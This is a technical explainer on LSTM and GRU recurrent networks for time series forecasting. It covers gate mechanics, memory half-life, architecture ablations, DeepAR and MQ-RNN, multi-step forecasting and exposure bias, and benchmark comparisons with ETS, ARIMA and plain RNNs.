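$$\frac{d c_t}{d c_{t-1}} = f_t + \left( c_{t-1}\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} + \tilde c_t\,\frac{\partial i_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} + i_t\,\frac{\partial \tilde c_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \right)\frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial c_{t-1}}.$$

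The three terms in brackets are the paths through the forget gate (0.063 in the example), the input gate (−0.074) and the candidate (0.182). Their sum, 0.172, is multiplied by 0.335, the effect of the old cell state on the old output, so the extra paths raise the full derivative by 0.058, from 0.802 to 0.860. The output gate adds a path that takes two steps, because it changes $h_t$, which affects the cell state only at the next step.

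These paths contain weights, so they can still make an LSTM's gradient explode. Jozefowicz and colleagues clipped the gradient's length in all their experiments, with thresholds from 1 to 20. But Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, found that clipping gradients to between −1 and 1 worsened the results on speech data.

In the original training algorithm, an error signal that reached a gate or the candidate changed the weights there but went no further back in time. Because of this, and because the 1997 cell had no forget gate, the derivative of the cell state from one step to the next was exactly 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber show that the signal changes size only when it enters the cell, through the output gate and the squashing function, and when it leaves, through the input side, regardless of how many time steps lie between.

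Because of the truncation, the algorithm could not easily learn some combinations of distant inputs. Their example is a target that equals 1 if exactly one of two widely separated inputs is 1. Storing only one of the inputs does not reduce the expected error, so the network cannot learn the solution in stages. According to Greff and colleagues, Alex Graves and Schmidhuber introduced training with the full gradient. Using the full gradient also made programs more reliable, because programmers could check it by changing each weight slightly and measuring the error again.

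### How long a cell remembers

With a constant forget gate $f$, a fraction $f^n$ of the old content remains after $n$ steps. Setting $f^n$ to one half gives the half-life of the memory:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln f}.$$

A forget gate held at 0.99 halves the cell's content every 69 steps. After a week of hourly data, or 168 steps, 18% of the content remains, along with 18% of the gradient on the direct path. Early in training, when the weights are small, the forget bias $b_f$ mostly determines the gate's value.

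| Forget bias | Gate | Half-life (steps) | Left after 168 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.2 | 1 × 10⁻²³ |
| 2 | 0.881 | 5.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4.595 | 0.99 | 69 | 18% |
| 5.5 | 0.996 | 170 | 50% |

An LSTM with a forget bias of 0 therefore starts out with a vanishing gradient. Jozefowicz and colleagues warn that this can make the network wrongly seem incapable of learning long dependencies. They recommend a bias of 1 for every LSTM, an idea that goes back to Gers and colleagues. Raising the bias from 0 to 1 lengthens the half-life only from 1 step to 2.2, but it makes the signal from 10 steps ago about 45 times stronger, and training can then raise the gate's value further. For a dependency a week back in hourly data, a bias of 1 is still far too low to give a usable signal at the start of training.

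After training, the forget gate can vary from hour to hour. For the machine whose output depends on the time since its last overhaul, one cell could add 0.01 to its state every hour, with a forget gate near 0 in the hour of the overhaul and very close to 1 at all other times. Its state would then measure the time since the overhaul, however long that is. The gate has to be very close to 1 because at 0.99 the state would level off at 1.

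### Exponential smoothing as a special case

Suppose all the weights into the gates are zero, so that only the offsets matter, and these offsets make the forget gate $1-a$ and the input gate $a$. If the candidate is the observation itself, without tanh, the cell update becomes

$$c_t = (1-a)\,c_{t-1} + a\,x_t,$$

which is exponential smoothing. With $a = 0.3$, the forget gate is 0.7 and the half-life is 1.9 steps. If the output also passes through unchanged, the cell's output is the smoothing forecast.

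An LSTM can change these two numbers at every step. Suppose the smoothed level of electricity load is 900 megawatts, and load drops to 700 on a public holiday. Smoothing with $a = 0.3$ lowers the level to 840, which makes forecasts for the following days too low. An LSTM that receives a holiday indicator as a covariate can learn to close the input gate and keep the forget gate near 1 on that day, so the level stays near 900. The two gate values also don't have to add up to 1, so a cell can count or accumulate as well as average.

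### Peepholes and the GRU

In the equations above, the gates depend on the output $h_{t-1}$ but not directly on the cell state, so the content of the cell cannot affect them when the output gate is closed. Gers and Schmidhuber added peephole connections in 2000 to make precise timings easier to learn. Peepholes add a weighted copy of $c_{t-1}$ to the sums for the forget and input gates, and a weighted copy of $c_t$ to the sum for the output gate. Each cell has one peephole weight per gate, so a network with 20 units gains only 60 weights.

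Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues went in the other direction in 2014 with the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has no separate cell state:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t + b_r), \qquad z_t = \sigma(W_z h_{t-1} + U_z x_t + b_z),\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + U_h x_t + b_h),\\
h_t &= z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-z_t) \odot \tilde h_t.
\end{aligned}$$

The update gate $z_t$ replaces both the forget and the input gate, and it also scales the gradient along the direct path. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. The last line is exponential smoothing of the candidates with a variable weight, $1-z_t$. Each new state is a weighted average of two values between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range, which prevents it from drifting away but also from accumulating without limit. With 20 units and one input, the GRU has 1,320 weights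 in its update, three quarters as many as the LSTM.

### Which parts matter

Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each with one change. The tasks were classifying speech sounds, recognising handwriting and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. For each of the nine designs on each task, they trained 200 networks with randomly chosen settings, 5,400 in all, and compared the best tenth of each 200.

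Removing either the forget gate or the tanh that squashes the cell state before output made results significantly worse on all three tasks (speech, handwriting and music). Without this tanh, the output can grow without limit. Removing the input gate, the output gate or the tanh in the candidate hurt results on speech and handwriting but made no significant difference on music. Removing the peepholes had no significant effect on any task, nor did coupling the input and forget gates so that $f_t = 1 - i_t$, as in a GRU. The learning rate mattered more than most of these choices and accounted for over two thirds of the variation in test results due to hyperparameters.

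Jozefowicz and colleagues measured how much each gate contributes on three tasks. In the arithmetic task, the network read two numbers with random letters mixed in and wrote out their sum or difference. In the XML task, it predicted the next character of nested tags. In the third task, it predicted the next word of English text. For that task, the table gives the larger networks' perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per word, where lower is better.

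| Network | Arithmetic accuracy | XML accuracy | Text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 29.5% | 32.1% | 97.7 |
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| LSTM without forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 100.8 |
| LSTM without input gate | 75.1% | 41.4% | 85.1 |
| LSTM without output gate | 86.7% | 42.1% | 82.3 |
| LSTM with forget bias of 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 91.7 |

Without the forget gate, the LSTM was no better than a plain RNN on any of the three tasks. Jozefowicz and colleagues call this gate relatively unimportant for language, which fits the accuracies of their smaller networks, but removing it raised perplexity substantially, from 81.4 to 100.8. The input gate mattered less and the output gate least. The accuracies are the best that each design reached in a search over settings, so gaps of a point or less, such as the one between the GRU and the LSTM on arithmetic,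 are weak evidence that one design is better.

The ranking also depends on the data. On one collection of folk tunes, with dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the plain RNN and the LSTMs without an input gate or without an output gate did better than the complete LSTM. Jozefowicz and colleagues also searched through 10,000 other designs. The three best resembled the GRU, and no design beat both the LSTM and the GRU under all conditions.

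*LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* and *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* agree on the forget gate but disagree on the output gate. The output gate was significant for speech and handwriting in the first study, but nearly dispensable for arithmetic and text in the second. Greff and colleagues, who wrote the first, suggest that continuous signals need all the gates. This may not apply to business and energy series, even though they are continuous, because forecasting demand is a different task from classifying a speech sound and neither study tested ordinary forecasting data. In the second study, Jozefowicz and colleagues also cut the backward calculation off after 35 steps, so their results provide little evidence about very long gaps.

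Neither study tested an LSTM with only a forget gate. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) proposes that design. It also describes the minimal gated unit, an earlier simplification of the GRU that has a single gate and performed similarly to the standard GRU with two thirds of the parameters.

### The memory still decays exponentially

In the strict statistical sense, a stationary series has long memory if its autocovariances, the covariances between values $k$ steps apart, sum to infinity over all lags. This happens when they decline in proportion to a power of the lag such as $k^{-0.2}$. If they decline exponentially, the sum is finite and the series has short memory. From lag 168 to lag 1,680, $k^{-0.2}$ falls by 37%, while $0.99^k$ becomes about four million times smaller.

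Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?*, asked whether a recurrent network can generate a series with long memory. They fed the network's forecast plus random noise back in as its only input. The influence of the past decays exponentially if the new state's norm is at most $a$ times the old state's norm, plus a constant, with $a$ below 1. The LSTM satisfies this condition when its inputs and outputs are bounded and its forget gates stay below some limit less than 1. Such a limit always exists with finite weights and bounded inputs, because a sigmoid reaches 1 only for an infinite input.

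A plain RNN with tanh and a bounded output function also has short memory by this definition, so the theorem does not distinguish it from an LSTM. The theorem describes behavior as the lag grows without limit, whereas a forecaster cares about a finite range of lags. Within that range, several cells with different half-lives can together approximate a slow decline that resembles a power law.

Covariates may have long memory themselves, so Zhao and colleagues also looked at how fast the effect of an input falls with its age. They proved that an LSTM with constant gates does not have long memory by this measure either. They then built a filter that applies slowly declining weights to the last 100 values and added it to both kinds of network.

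Zhao and colleagues tested one-step forecasts on an artificial long-memory series, the size of daily moves in the Dow Jones index, road traffic and tree rings, training each network from 100 random starts. The plain RNN with the filter had a lower average error than the standard LSTM on all four series, and the difference was significant on all but the Dow Jones data. The error was 4% lower on the artificial series and lower by about 1% or less on the others. Adding the filter to the LSTM made its average error slightly worse on every series, which they suspect is because the filter makes the LSTM harder to train.

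On the artificial series, the best of the 100 standard LSTMs had a root mean squared error of 1.027. ARFIMA, a statistical long-memory model of the same type as the process that generated the data, had an error of 1.026. At a horizon of one step, the lack of long memory barely increased the best LSTM's error.

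## How is an LSTM built and trained to produce forecasts?

An LSTM cell works best with inputs of moderate size, but monthly sales may run into the thousands, grow every year and peak each December. Forecasters therefore transform the series before feeding it to the network and reverse the transformations afterwards. In *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl (2017) describe a complete procedure and test it on the 72 monthly series of the CIF 2016 forecasting competition, most of which required forecasts for the next 12 months.

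### Preparing a monthly series

The procedure starts by taking the logarithm of every value. If sales rise by 30% each December, the increase is 30 units at a level of 100 and 300 units at a level of 1,000, but in logarithms it is 0.26 both times. The next step can only subtract a seasonal pattern of fixed size, so the increase has to be constant. If a series contains zeros, the procedure first adds 1 to every value. However, small errors in logarithms can become large errors in the original units.

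STL then splits the series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder by repeated local smoothing. Bandara and colleagues force the seasonal pattern to be identical every year and subtract it. Otherwise, the network has to learn the pattern itself, which is hard when there is little data and different series peak in different months. STL needs at least two full years of data, so any seasonality in shorter series remains.

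Next, the program cuts the series into overlapping windows, each with 15 months of input and the following 12 months as the target. The input length follows a rule of thumb: 1.25 times the longer of the forecast horizon and the seasonal period. A series of 108 months gives about 80 windows. The LSTM processes them in order, one window per time step. If it received only one value per step, its state would have to hold everything relevant from the past year.

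The last step, local normalisation, subtracts the trend value of the last input month from every value in the window, including the targets. On a log scale, this is the same as dividing sales by their current level, so products that sell 10 and 10,000 units a month produce inputs of similar size. The LSTM's outputs are bounded and the weights that turn them into forecasts are fixed after training, so the forecasts have a fixed upper limit, which sales would eventually exceed if they kept growing. Normalisation makes this limit apply only to growth within a window.

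Bandara and colleagues tested this on 16 artificial series with exponential trends. The forecasts followed even the steepest series accurately over 24 steps, although its values went beyond the range of the training data. The method still effectively limits the forecast trend to the steepest one in the training windows. Another weakness is that STL smooths each month using values from before and after it, so the trend values in the training windows contain some information from later months that is not available at the forecast origin.

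### Through the network and back

In a stacked network, each LSTM layer passes its outputs to the next layer at the same time step. Hewamalage and colleagues, who used nearly the same preparation, mostly tried one or two layers of 20 to 50 units. With 20 units and 15 inputs, a standard first layer has 2,880 weights and a second layer has 3,280. A linear layer with another 240 weights then converts the top layer's 20 outputs into 12 forecasts.

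The table follows an invented series whose last observation is a December with sales of 1,300. The forecast is for the following July.

| December's sales on the way in | Value | July's forecast on the way out | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 1,300 | Seventh output of the network | 0.040 |
| Take the logarithm | 7.170 | Add the latest trend value (6.900) | 6.940 |
| Subtract December's seasonal component (0.250) | 6.920 | Add July's seasonal component (−0.100) | 6.840 |
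| Subtract the latest trend value (6.900) | 0.020 | Take the exponential | 934 |

If the forecaster forgot to restore July's seasonal component, the forecast would be 1,033, or 11% too high. For count data, the program also rounds the result and replaces negative forecasts with zero.

During training, the stacked network makes a 12-month forecast at every time step, and the program adds up the errors. Hewamalage and colleagues add random noise to the inputs and penalise large weights to reduce overfitting. They hold back the last 12 months, or the length of the forecast horizon if it differs, to choose settings such as the learning rate. They then retrain on the whole series so the final network also learns from the most recent data.

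### Reaching several steps ahead

The network above forecasts all 12 months at once. The recursive strategy instead trains a model to forecast one month ahead, feeds each forecast back in as if it were an observation, and repeats this until month 12. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) describes this strategy as simple and needing few parameters, but prone to accumulating errors. The direct strategy trains 12 separate models, one for each future month. No forecast depends on another, but the models cannot share what they learn. *Stratify* (2024) describes a combination of the two, called rectify, in which a recursive model makes the forecasts and a separate model for each month corrects them.

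Encoder-decoder networks come from machine translation. One LSTM, the encoder, reads the history, and its final state becomes the starting state of a second LSTM, the decoder. The decoder produces one forecast per step and receives its previous forecast as input, so this design is recursive too. The decoder can also receive covariates known in advance, such as a promotion planned for month 7. Hewamalage and colleagues found a decoder significantly less accurate than a plain linear layer that outputs all the months at once.

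Studies that compare networks now commonly have each one forecast the whole horizon at once. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) does this for all nine architectures it tests, partly so that accumulated errors do not distort the ranking.

### What happens when forecasts become inputs

Recursive models usually train with teacher forcing, receiving the true previous value at every step. When they forecast, they use their own previous forecasts instead, which contain errors. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

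Errors can build up even in a linear model. Suppose each value is $\phi$ times the previous one plus noise, and the model has estimated the coefficient as $\hat\phi$. After $h$ steps, the error from the wrong coefficient is

$$(\hat\phi^{\,h} - \phi^{\,h})\,x_T.$$

A 365-day forecast diverges exponentially only if the estimated coefficient exceeds 1. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) warns that even a small bias in the coefficient causes this divergence, and that forecasting 12 monthly steps instead limits the error. But with a true coefficient of 0.99 and an estimate of 0.995, the error is 6% of the last observation after 12 steps, peaks at 25% after 138 steps, and then shrinks because the forecast and the correct value both approach zero. With an estimate of 1.01, the forecast after 365 steps is 38 times the last observation.

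Nonlinear networks have a further problem. Two models can have identical one-step errors and still give different forecasts for the second step, because training with true values may never include an input that contains a forecast. *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* (Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho, 2026) analyses this problem by comparing two models with slightly different one-step forecasts. Their difference after two steps is approximately the sum of two parts. One is the first-step difference multiplied by the model's sensitivity to its latest input, so a difference of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.8 contribute 8. The other is the difference between the two models' next forecasts when both are given the same input containing a forecast.

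Green and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to distinguish real inputs from inputs that contained forecasts. Its accuracy generally rose with the number of steps, strongly on electricity transformer data (ETTh1) and only weakly on weather data.

A common remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly replaces some of the true values with the model's own forecasts during training. In the same study, it raised the squared error on ETTh1 by 4 to 7%. On the Mackey-Glass series, an artificial benchmark, it lowered the error by 3% at the shortest horizons and 11% at the longest. It made little difference on the weather data. These results are for feed-forward networks, but GRUs showed the same general patterns. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) mentions a more drastic proposal, which is to train only on the model's own forecasts. This loses the faster convergence of teacher forcing and may prevent convergence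 altogether.

Recursive forecasts are not always worse than direct ones. In *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Green, Day and Abdallah (2025) question the usual rule that recursive forecasts have higher bias and lower variance. With nonlinear models, applying the same function repeatedly can represent more complex patterns, which may reduce bias but amplify variance. Outputting the whole horizon at once is still a sensible default for an LSTM that makes point forecasts, since it removes the mismatch between training and use.

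### DeepAR predicts a distribution and samples from it

Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, built a global LSTM at Amazon that outputs the parameters of a probability distribution for the next value. For real-valued data, these are the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a normal distribution. Training maximises the likelihood, the probability (or density) that the model assigned to the values that occurred. For a normal distribution, this is equivalent to minimising the sum over all steps of

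$$\log\sigma + \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the mean is wrong by 2 units, this expression is 2.0 for $\sigma = 1$, 1.19 for $\sigma = 2$ and 1.51 for $\sigma = 4$. Training therefore discourages distributions that are too narrow or too wide.

DeepAR models sales counts with the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$. With a mean of $\mu = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 7.7, which is large enough to allow for erratic demand.

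Average sales of Amazon's products differ by several orders of magnitude. A count distribution needs whole numbers, so the data can't be rescaled in advance. DeepAR instead divides the network's past input values by $\nu$, which is one plus the series' mean, and multiplies the predicted mean by $\nu$. During training, it also selects windows with a probability proportional to $\nu$, so a product that averages 999 sales a week appears 500 times as often as one that averages a single sale. Without this weighting, the few best-selling products would rarely appear, and the network would fit them poorly.

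The network receives covariates at every time step. Salinas and colleagues used the age of the series, calendar variables such as the week of the year, and a learned vector for the product category. Forecasters can also include prices and promotions if they know their future values. Some training windows begin before a product's first sale, with zeros for the period before it, so the network can learn how new products behave.

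DeepAR reads the history, draws a random value from its predicted distribution for the first future week, then feeds that value back in to draw the next. Each complete run produces one sample path, and Salinas and colleagues generated 200 paths for each forecast. The 200 values for a given week provide its quantiles. Summing each path over nine weeks gives the distribution of total demand, which a shop needs if deliveries take nine weeks. If each week has a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of the total is 30 when the weeks are independent and 90 when they are perfectly correlated. When the researchers shuffled the samples within each week, which removed the correlation between weeks, the loss for the 0.9 quantile of a nine-week total rose by 10%.

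The DeepAR paper compares its model with the strongest earlier method on each of three sales datasets. That method was an autoregressive model with a negative binomial distribution for car parts and a state space model with covariates for Amazon's products. The table gives the quantile loss relative to that method, averaged over the 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles and several forecast periods.

| Dataset | Series | DeepAR | Negative binomial LSTM without scaling or weighted sampling | ETS |
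|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts, monthly | 1,046 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| Amazon products, weekly (subset) | 39,700 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| Amazon products, weekly | 534,884 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.11 |

The average improvement was about 15%. On the Amazon subset, the LSTM beat the state space model only when it included the treatment of scale, and was 17% worse without it. The advantage also shrank at longer horizons. On the full Amazon dataset, DeepAR reduced the loss for the median by 41% over the first two weeks but by only 1% over a 12-week period that began three weeks later. ETS used no covariates, so the comparison partly reflects the value of that extra information.

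The tests on hourly data compared DeepAR only with matrix factorisation, which represents many series as combinations of a few shared patterns. DeepAR's total absolute error was 7% of total electricity consumption, against 16% for matrix factorisation. On road traffic, DeepAR's error was 17%, against 20%. The comparison did not include a seasonal naive forecast or ETS, so it is weak evidence that DeepAR beats standard methods on hourly data.

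### MQ-RNN predicts quantiles for the whole horizon

Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, also at Amazon, introduced MQ-RNN in *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (2017). The model neither assumes a distribution nor feeds its forecasts back in as inputs. An LSTM reads the history, and a feed-forward network combines the LSTM's state with all known future covariates to produce one summary for each future week and another that all weeks share. A smaller feed-forward network, with the same weights for every week, then turns each week's summary, the shared summary and that week's covariates into quantiles. Because each week's covariates enter separately, the model can forecast a sharp peak in the week of a promotion. Training minimises the quantile loss over all weeks and quantiles.

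Wen and colleagues tested MQ-RNN on weekly demand for about 60,000 Amazon products, with horizons of up to 52 weeks. It was more accurate at every horizon than versions with one or more of its features changed. A version that assumed a log-normal distribution had 80% prediction intervals almost twice as wide as MQ-RNN's on average. To their surprise, a recursive encoder-decoder was at no disadvantage at long horizons, although its forecasts were usually flat. Adding the last 52 weeks of demand as lagged inputs gave the best recurrent version, but a convolutional encoder did better.

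MQ-RNN was also tested on two tasks from the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition after the competition had ended. Its quantile loss was 2.63 for electricity prices and 7.43 for load, compared with 2.72 and 7.45 for the winners. The difference on load is too small to show that MQ-RNN was better.

Much of the improvement on Amazon's data came from a training scheme called forking sequences. The usual method cuts each series at a randomly chosen origin and trains on the forecast from there. MQ-RNN instead makes a complete forecast at every time step in a single pass, as does the stacked network for monthly data. Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Forking-Sequences*, compared the two methods on 16 datasets from forecasting competitions. With an LSTM encoder, forking sequences improved a scaled CRPS by a median of 49%. They point out that larger batches can also make the gradient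 less noisy, though they require more computation, so some of the improvement may come from getting more training out of each pass. Averaging forecasts for the same date from successive origins also made LSTM forecasts about 13% less volatile without reducing accuracy.

Unlike DeepAR's sample paths, MQ-RNN's quantiles cannot give the distribution of total demand over nine weeks, because they don't show how likely two weeks of high demand are to occur together. Separate quantile outputs can also cross, for example when the 0.9 quantile falls below the median. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan, Park and colleagues, 2022) proposes a model that avoids both problems by predicting the joint distribution of all future steps directly.

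### The cost of training

A graphics processor can handle many series and all the units of a layer at once, but an LSTM must compute its state for hour 49 before its state for hour 50. A week of hourly data therefore requires 168 steps forward and another 168 backward, one after another, however many processors are available. For the load forecast, Wen and colleagues shortened the sequence by running the encoder on daily steps, so that 56 days took 56 steps instead of 1,344. The output remained hourly.

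Hewamalage and colleagues measured total computing time on 111 daily series of cash withdrawals, using 25 processor cores. Their best LSTM took 14.3 hours, compared with 18 minutes for automatic ARIMA and 53 seconds for ETS. A 50-trial search for good settings took up 73% of the LSTM's time. On one category of the M3 data, where a GRU did best, its final training and testing took 9.4 minutes, compared with 14.2 minutes for ARIMA. A global network can forecast from new origins without retraining. DeepAR took ten hours to train and forecast on more than half a million series with a single graphics processor.

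Hewamalage and colleagues found that the learning rate needed careful tuning, while the number of units per layer had little effect. They also tried COCOB, an optimiser that adjusts the learning rate automatically, and preferred it because it leaves one fewer setting to tune.

Even with identical data and settings, different random starting weights lead to different forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore trained each network from ten random seeds and used the median of the ten forecasts for each future step. Combining forecasts reduces the variation between runs. For example, if the seed alone causes a standard deviation of 4 units and the runs are independent, the mean of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 1.3. Errors that all ten networks share, such as missing a change in trend, remain. Hewamalage and colleagues chose the settings only once, because repeating the search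 for every seed would have taken too much computation, so combining the runs does not correct for an unlucky choice of settings. Training ten networks takes ten times the computation of training one, but the ten runs can proceed in parallel, unlike the time steps within each network.

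## Do gates improve forecasts over plain recurrent networks?

On artificial tasks that require long memory, networks with gates can succeed where plain recurrent networks learn nothing. In Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's tests, the LSTM bridged gaps of 1,000 steps, while the Elman network, a plain RNN, never learned a task with a gap of nine. In *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks* (2002), Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs with peepholes to distinguish spikes 49 steps apart from spikes 50 steps apart. Forecasting monthly sales or tourist arrivals rarely requires this kind of memory, and the evidence that gates make such forecasts more accurate is much weaker.

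### Six collections and three kinds of cell

Hewamalage and colleagues compared the plain RNN, the GRU and an LSTM with peepholes on six collections:

- CIF 2016: 72 monthly series, some from banking and the rest artificial
- Wikipedia: daily views of 997 pages
- M3: 1,428 monthly series from business, finance and demography
- NN5: daily withdrawals from 111 cash machines
- Tourism: 366 monthly series
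- M4: 48,000 monthly series from similar fields to M3

They combined each cell with four network designs and three optimisers, giving 36 recurrent models. The first design, a stacked network, reads a window of values at each time step and learns from its forecast at every step. Two others learn only from the forecast at the last step; one reads windows and the other reads single values. The fourth is an encoder-decoder. An automatic search tuned each model's settings, and the final forecast was the median over ten random seeds. The benchmarks were automatic ETS, automatic ARIMA and a pooled linear regression on past values.

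The table shows mean sMAPE in per cent. The stacked networks use the COCOB optimiser and data with the seasonality removed. The "best" columns show the lowest test error each cell reached with any combination of design, optimiser and data preparation.

| Collection | Stacked LSTM | Stacked plain RNN | Best LSTM | Best plain RNN | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIF 2016 | 10.40 | 10.57 | 10.23 | 10.28 | 11.88 | 11.70 |
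| Wikipedia | 47.14 | 47.38 | 45.68 | 45.69 | 53.50 | 47.96 |
| M3 | 14.44 | 14.93 | 14.19 | 14.20 | 14.14 | 14.25 |
| NN5 | 21.61 | 23.59 | 21.53 | 22.13 | 21.57 | 25.91 |
| Tourism | 21.12 | 21.72 | 19.76 | 19.44 | 19.02 | 19.74 |
| M4 | 14.13 | 14.24 | 13.39 | 13.42 | 13.53 | 13.08 |

The stacked LSTM had a lower error than the stacked plain RNN on every collection, but the gap was 8% on the cash withdrawals and at most about 3% elsewhere. The best versions of each cell were within 0.5% of each other on four collections, and the plain RNN was ahead on tourism. A forecaster could not have picked these versions in advance, because they were selected by their error on the test data, but they show that a plain RNN can reach almost the same accuracy as an LSTM.

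Across all the models, the LSTM ranked best, the GRU second and the plain RNN last. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.101), so if the cells were equally good, chance would produce differences at least this large about one time in ten. This is weak evidence that the LSTM is better, but it doesn't prove the cells are equal.

No recurrent model was significantly better than either statistical benchmark, ETS or ARIMA, on CIF 2016, M3, tourism or M4. On the cash withdrawals, some were significantly better than ARIMA, but none was significantly better than ETS. The Wikipedia data was the only dataset on which some recurrent models significantly beat both. When the pooled regression was given as many past values as the networks' input windows hold, its error was lower than the stacked LSTM's on M3 (14.36) and M4 (13.75), nearly the same on tourism (21.10) and clearly higher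 on CIF 2016 (12.89).

### Giving each cell the same number of weights

In the main comparison, the search chose the number of units from the same range for every type of cell. An LSTM has about four times as many weights as a plain RNN with the same number of units, so its small advantage might have come from its size. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore repeated the test on four collections, tuning the total number of weights between 2,000 and 25,000 for every type of cell. The ranking stayed the same, and the difference was again not significant (p = 0.174).

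| Collection | LSTM | GRU | Plain RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIF 2016 | 10.54 | 10.69 | 10.66 |
| Wikipedia | 45.93 | 45.77 | 129.23 |
| M3 | 14.44 | 14.67 | 14.99 |
| NN5 | 24.04 | 22.46 | 24.67 |

The plain RNN failed completely on the Wikipedia data, with an error of 129%. The cell itself could handle the data, since the same design had an error of 45.79% when the search tuned the number of units instead. The significance test uses ranks, so it treats this failure like any other last place and doesn't measure how much the error would matter in practice.

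Gated networks can also fail to train. On the tourism data with the seasonality left in, all four GRU designs trained with the Adagrad optimiser had an sMAPE of 199.97%, almost the maximum possible.

### Preparation matters more than the cell

Removing the seasonality first had a much larger effect than changing the cell. For the stacked LSTM, it reduced the error from 15.3% to 10.4% on CIF 2016 and from 18.0% to 14.4% on M3. It significantly improved accuracy on CIF 2016, M3 and tourism, made no significant difference on the cash withdrawals, and significantly reduced accuracy on the Wikipedia data, where seasonality is weak.

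Hewamalage and colleagues attribute the cash withdrawal result to how similar the series are. All 111 cover the same dates and have almost the same weekly pattern, so one global network can learn it. The tourism series begin and end at different times and peak in different months. The researchers recommend removing the seasonality unless the series share a pattern and cover the same period.

On the two daily collections, forecasts were also significantly better with an input window slightly longer than the forecast horizon than with one slightly longer than a week. For the cash withdrawals, these windows were 70 and 9 days. With the seasonality left in, the longer window reduced the stacked LSTM's error from 26.3% to 22.7% and the plain RNN's from 23.6% to 22.8%.

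The pooled regression has no state, so it shows more clearly how much direct access to past values helps. On the monthly tourism data, its error was 31.3% with the last ten months as input and 21.1% with a window of more than a year, which includes the same month of the previous year. Replacing the plain cell in the stacked network with an LSTM cell reduced that network's error on the same data by only 0.6 percentage points.

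Of the four network designs, the encoder-decoder did worst. The stacked network was the most accurate on most series, but a few series with very large errors raised its mean sMAPE.

### Does the preparation hide the benefit of gates?

Removing the seasonality and supplying a window both reduce how much the network has to remember, so they might hide an advantage of the LSTM. If so, the LSTM should outperform a plain recurrent network when the forecaster skips these steps.

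The table, compiled from the published errors, shows how often each cell had the lower mean sMAPE when the collection, optimiser and network design were the same. The windowed network is the stacked network with its standard window. The network that reads single values has a linear output layer. There are fewer pairs with the seasonality left in because M4 is missing from those comparisons.

| Input at each step | Seasonality | LSTM lower | Plain RNN lower | Equal |
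|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Removed | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Window | Left in | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Single value | Removed | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Single value | Left in | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The LSTM had a consistent advantage over the plain recurrent cell only with the most preparation. When the network read one value at a time and had to carry the seasonal pattern in its state, the two cells did about equally well. The pairs within a row share data, so the counts are not independent evidence, but they don't suggest that preparation hides a large benefit from gating.

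A more likely explanation is that the important lags are short. The weekly pattern in the cash withdrawals spans seven steps, and the yearly pattern in monthly data spans 12. Even if a plain RNN keeps only 90% of the signal at each step, 28% remains after 12 steps, which is weak but usable.

In 2001, members of the group that developed the LSTM reported that its advantage over feed-forward networks with a fixed input window did not extend to the Mackey-Glass series or to measurements of a laser's intensity. A window of recent values is enough to predict both. The researchers suggested using an LSTM only when simpler methods fail.

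The stacked networks tested by Hewamalage and colleagues show no clear pattern of the LSTM losing ground on short series, where having more weights to fit could also put it at a disadvantage. Its lead over the plain RNN was 3% on M3, where no series has more than 126 values, 0.5% on the Wikipedia data, with 550 values per series, and 8% on the cash withdrawals, with 735.

### Electricity load and phone calls

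Bianchi, Maiorino and colleagues (2017) compared the three cells on load forecasting in *An overview and comparative analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They gave the networks equal numbers of weights from the start, at four sizes between about 1,800 and 10,000 weights, and tried 500 random configurations of each network. They also tested echo state networks, in which the recurrent weights stay random and only the output layer is trained, and NARX networks, which receive several recent inputs and outputs directly.

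There were three real series, each with a forecast 24 hours ahead:

- **Phone calls in Ivory Coast.** All the networks had very similar errors on this hourly series.
- **Electricity from one feeder in Rome, measured every ten minutes.** The echo state network was best. The plain RNN, LSTM and GRU were almost level.
- **Total hourly load of a US energy supplier, with temperature as a covariate.** The plain RNN and the GRU had the lowest errors.

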